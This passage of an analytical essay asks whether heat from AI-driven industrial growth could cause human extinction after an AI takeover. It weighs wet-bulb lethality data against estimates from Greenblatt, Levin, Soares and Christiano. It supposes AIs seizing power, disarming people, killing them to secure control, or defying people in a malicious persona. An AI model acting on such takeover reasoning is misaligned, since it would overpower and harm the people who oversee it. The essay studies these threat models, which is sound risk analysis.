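A core temperature of 43 °C is almost always fatal. These figures are for healthy people, and heat kills others much sooner. *Reclassifying lethal heat* (2026) finds that none of the deadly heatwaves in its catalogue exceeded a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C, and that more than half stayed below 25 °C. According to *The existential risk space of climate change*, the 2003 European and 2010 Russian heatwaves both caused deaths at wet-bulb temperatures below 28 °C.

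These are local temperatures, while the heat balance gives a global average. Sherwood and Huber calculated that a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C would first appear after about 7 °C of global warming, and that it would affect the regions where most people now live at 11 to 12 °C of warming, which is very close to the 12 K that defines the lethal level. *Observational and model evidence together support wide-spread exposure to noncompensable heat* notes that in later climate models, this wet-bulb temperature first appears at 3 to 4 °C of warming, in the Persian Gulf and South Asia.

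The danger spreads faster with the lower, measured threshold. Vecellio and colleagues project that in a world 4 °C warmer than before industrialisation, about 2.7 billion people would spend the equivalent of at least a week of daytime hours each year in heat their bodies could not shed, and for 1.5 billion it would be a month. Waste heat could warm the planet from today's climate to that 4 °C mark if energy use reached about 230 times what it is now, roughly a fifth of the lethal level.

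Air conditioning could keep people alive through such heat if whoever controlled the power stations let them have electricity. It would not save crops in open fields or the people who tend them. A model by the researchers Fan and McColl, described by Harvard, also accounts for direct sunlight. It projects that at only 2 °C of warming, 24 million farmers would face about eight days a year of heat that their bodies can't shed. CarbonCopy quotes Vecellio as warning that if warming continues, crops would fail and millions or billions of people would try to migrate.

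Whether hunger or heatstroke would kill most people depends on how fast the industry grew. If it doubled every month, warming could rise from the level that endangers 2.7 billion people to the full 12 K in a little over two months, before grain stocks ran out. If it doubled every year, the same rise would take more than two years, and hunger would come first.

### Greenblatt's estimate, cause by cause

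In a 2025 Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt estimates how likely each cause is. All the estimates assume that an AI takeover has already happened, and they exclude cases where the AIs gained power through deals with people and largely kept those deals. "Extinction" means that the takeover leads to all humans being dead within 300 years. "Death" includes some fates that a person would consider as bad as death, such as an AI rewriting their mind without consent.

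| Cause | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a high fraction of people die |
| AIs that want to kill people or drastically alter them | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if industry does not cause extinction | 5% | 25% of people die on average |
| All causes | about 25% | about 50% of people die on average |

The essay doesn't show how the first three rows produce the total for extinction, but treating them as independent gives a similar figure. The chance of escaping all three is 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or about 78 per cent, which leaves about a 22 per cent chance of extinction. Greenblatt rounds this to 25 per cent and expects about 35 per cent of people to die in the other 75 per cent of cases. That adds roughly another 25 percentage points, bringing the average toll to about half of humanity.

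Greenblatt bases the industrial figures on a roughly 70 per cent chance that AIs would have a slight motive to spare people and that this motive would be enough. Greenblatt then allows for a 30 per cent chance that AIs would care much more than slightly, and for the possibility that they would not want to expand quickly. Together, these bring the chance that industry kills a high fraction of people down to about 25 per cent.

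Greenblatt's examples of industrial expansion are boiling the oceans, taking apart the biosphere, killing people who are mildly in the way, and dismantling Earth. Heat has no separate figure, so on these numbers the chance that it causes extinction is at most 15 per cent and probably well below that.

Greenblatt treats the numbers as rough guesses. When LessWrong's editors featured the essay, Greenblatt called it "unfortunate" that they had not picked a better one on the subject. In the comments, Greenblatt raised two estimates, to about 35 per cent for industry killing most people and about 25 per cent for something effectively like extinction. With the revised estimates, the same multiplication gives about 32 per cent for extinction from all causes.

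Greenblatt's views had changed before. In a comment under Soares's 2023 post, Greenblatt first gave a 50 per cent chance that AIs would kill more than 99 per cent of people after a takeover. When someone asked why it was so high, Greenblatt lowered it to about a third, and later edited it to about 20 per cent. Greenblatt thinks that whether extinction after a takeover is 10 or 90 per cent likely should hardly affect anyone's actions, since people would lose control of the future in either case.

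### Would people fight back?

John Clark Levin, who writes about AI, likes parts of Greenblatt's approach but expects a takeover to kill either relatively few people or nearly everyone. His main reason is that people faced with the prospect of boiling oceans would resist desperately, and either they would defeat the AI early or it would exterminate them to end the threat. For industry to kill them instead, the AI would have to disarm them almost instantly. It would also have to care enough about people to avoid killing them while taking power, but not enough to avoid killing billions of them afterwards.

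Levin adds that societies often prevent disaster until their defences fail, and then losses rise sharply. Hospitals greatly reduce deaths in a pandemic, but many more people die if there are too many patients to treat. Levin also compares a takeover to an airliner accident. Most accidents kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

Levin gives a 29 per cent chance that superintelligence causes extinction or leaves a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions, an 8 per cent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 per cent of people, and a 63 per cent chance that it kills fewer than 1 per cent. Unlike Greenblatt's figures, these aren't conditional on a takeover. If a takeover happens, Levin expects about 89 per cent of people to die, compared with Greenblatt's 50 per cent. The 89 per cent is consistent with the other figures if takeovers occur only in the first two outcomes,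 which total 37 per cent, and about half of humanity dies in the second. Levin therefore seems to consider a takeover that kills few people very unlikely, while Greenblatt considers it quite possible.

The argument about resistance gives good reason to doubt that heat would be the first thing to kill people. People would notice a thousandfold growth in industry, and they would probably object when it took their land, before the temperature rose. But Greenblatt's figures start from when AIs already hold effectively all power. By then, resistance may have failed, or people may have handed over the power stations and armies without a fight, so they could see what was coming and be unable to stop it.

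The airliner comparison, which Levin calls loose, is less convincing. The force of a crash determines how many passengers die, whereas an AI could choose how many people to spare and could move some of them into shelters. Levin has a better argument against the idea that an AI would calmly calculate how much of the universe it would lose by delaying. When today's AIs defy people, Levin writes, they have usually lapsed into a confused or openly malicious persona. If more capable AIs failed in the same way, they might kill people even if they gained nothing by it, and might do so early.

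### Is extinction overdetermined?

Given these other causes of death, people would be unlikely to die from the oceans boiling. Even if heat killed them, they would die of hunger or heatstroke while the sea was still cool enough to swim in.

Defenders of the wider argument can accept this objection. Soares calls the conclusion that an AI would kill us "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each be enough to kill us, so ruling out one changes very little. On this view, an AI that did not burn the biosphere might block the Sun, and one that did neither would still have reason to remove humans as a possible threat.

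A made-up example shows when that is right. Suppose an indifferent AI might kill everyone by overheating Earth, taking the farmland, harvesting living matter or blocking the Sun, and that each of these independently has an 80 per cent chance of happening. The chance that at least one happens is 99.8 per cent, compared with 99.2 per cent if overheating is left out.

Suppose that the chance of the AI being indifferent to people is only 15 per cent, and that an AI with any concern for them would avoid all four causes of death. Extinction from these causes is then about 15 per cent likely, with or without the heat. All four depend on the AI being indifferent, so they are not separate reasons to expect extinction. Three of them also depend on the AI building a huge industry on Earth. If growth moved into space early enough, only the blocked Sun would remain.

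Soares's post explains why an AI would kill people if it were truly indifferent to them. In the comments, he acknowledges that showing people will probably die also requires an argument that AIs are unlikely to care about us, which he makes elsewhere. Christiano thinks complete indifference is a less likely cause of human extinction than war between AIs, killing by weak AIs during a takeover, or an AI with unusual preferences, such as wanting to turn Earth in particular into a giant data centre.

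Greenblatt's argument depends heavily on the premise that an AI would care at least a little about keeping people alive. Greenblatt put the chance of this at 85 per cent. A reader who commented under the essay found the reasoning sound but put the chance at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. With Greenblatt's allowance for cases in which a slight motive isn't enough, the reader's estimate lowers the chance that such a motive protects people from industrial expansion from about 70 per cent to about 10 per cent.

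Unlike the other causes of death, killing to secure a takeover doesn't require the AI to be completely indifferent to people. An AI that would accept a month's delay to keep people alive might still kill them if it thought they could defeat it, because it would lose far more by failing to take power than by waiting a month. Greenblatt agrees that very slight concern for people would do little to prevent such killing, though strong concern could. The AI might also kill for this reason even if it never built much on Earth.

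Someone who thinks an AI would almost certainly have to kill people to win can therefore drop the thermal scenario and be just as confident of extinction, but Greenblatt would have to lower the estimate. On the essay's figures, removing every form of industrial expansion would reduce the chance of extinction after a takeover from about 23 to about 9 per cent. Removing only heat would reduce it by less, because an AI that didn't care about people could still take their land.
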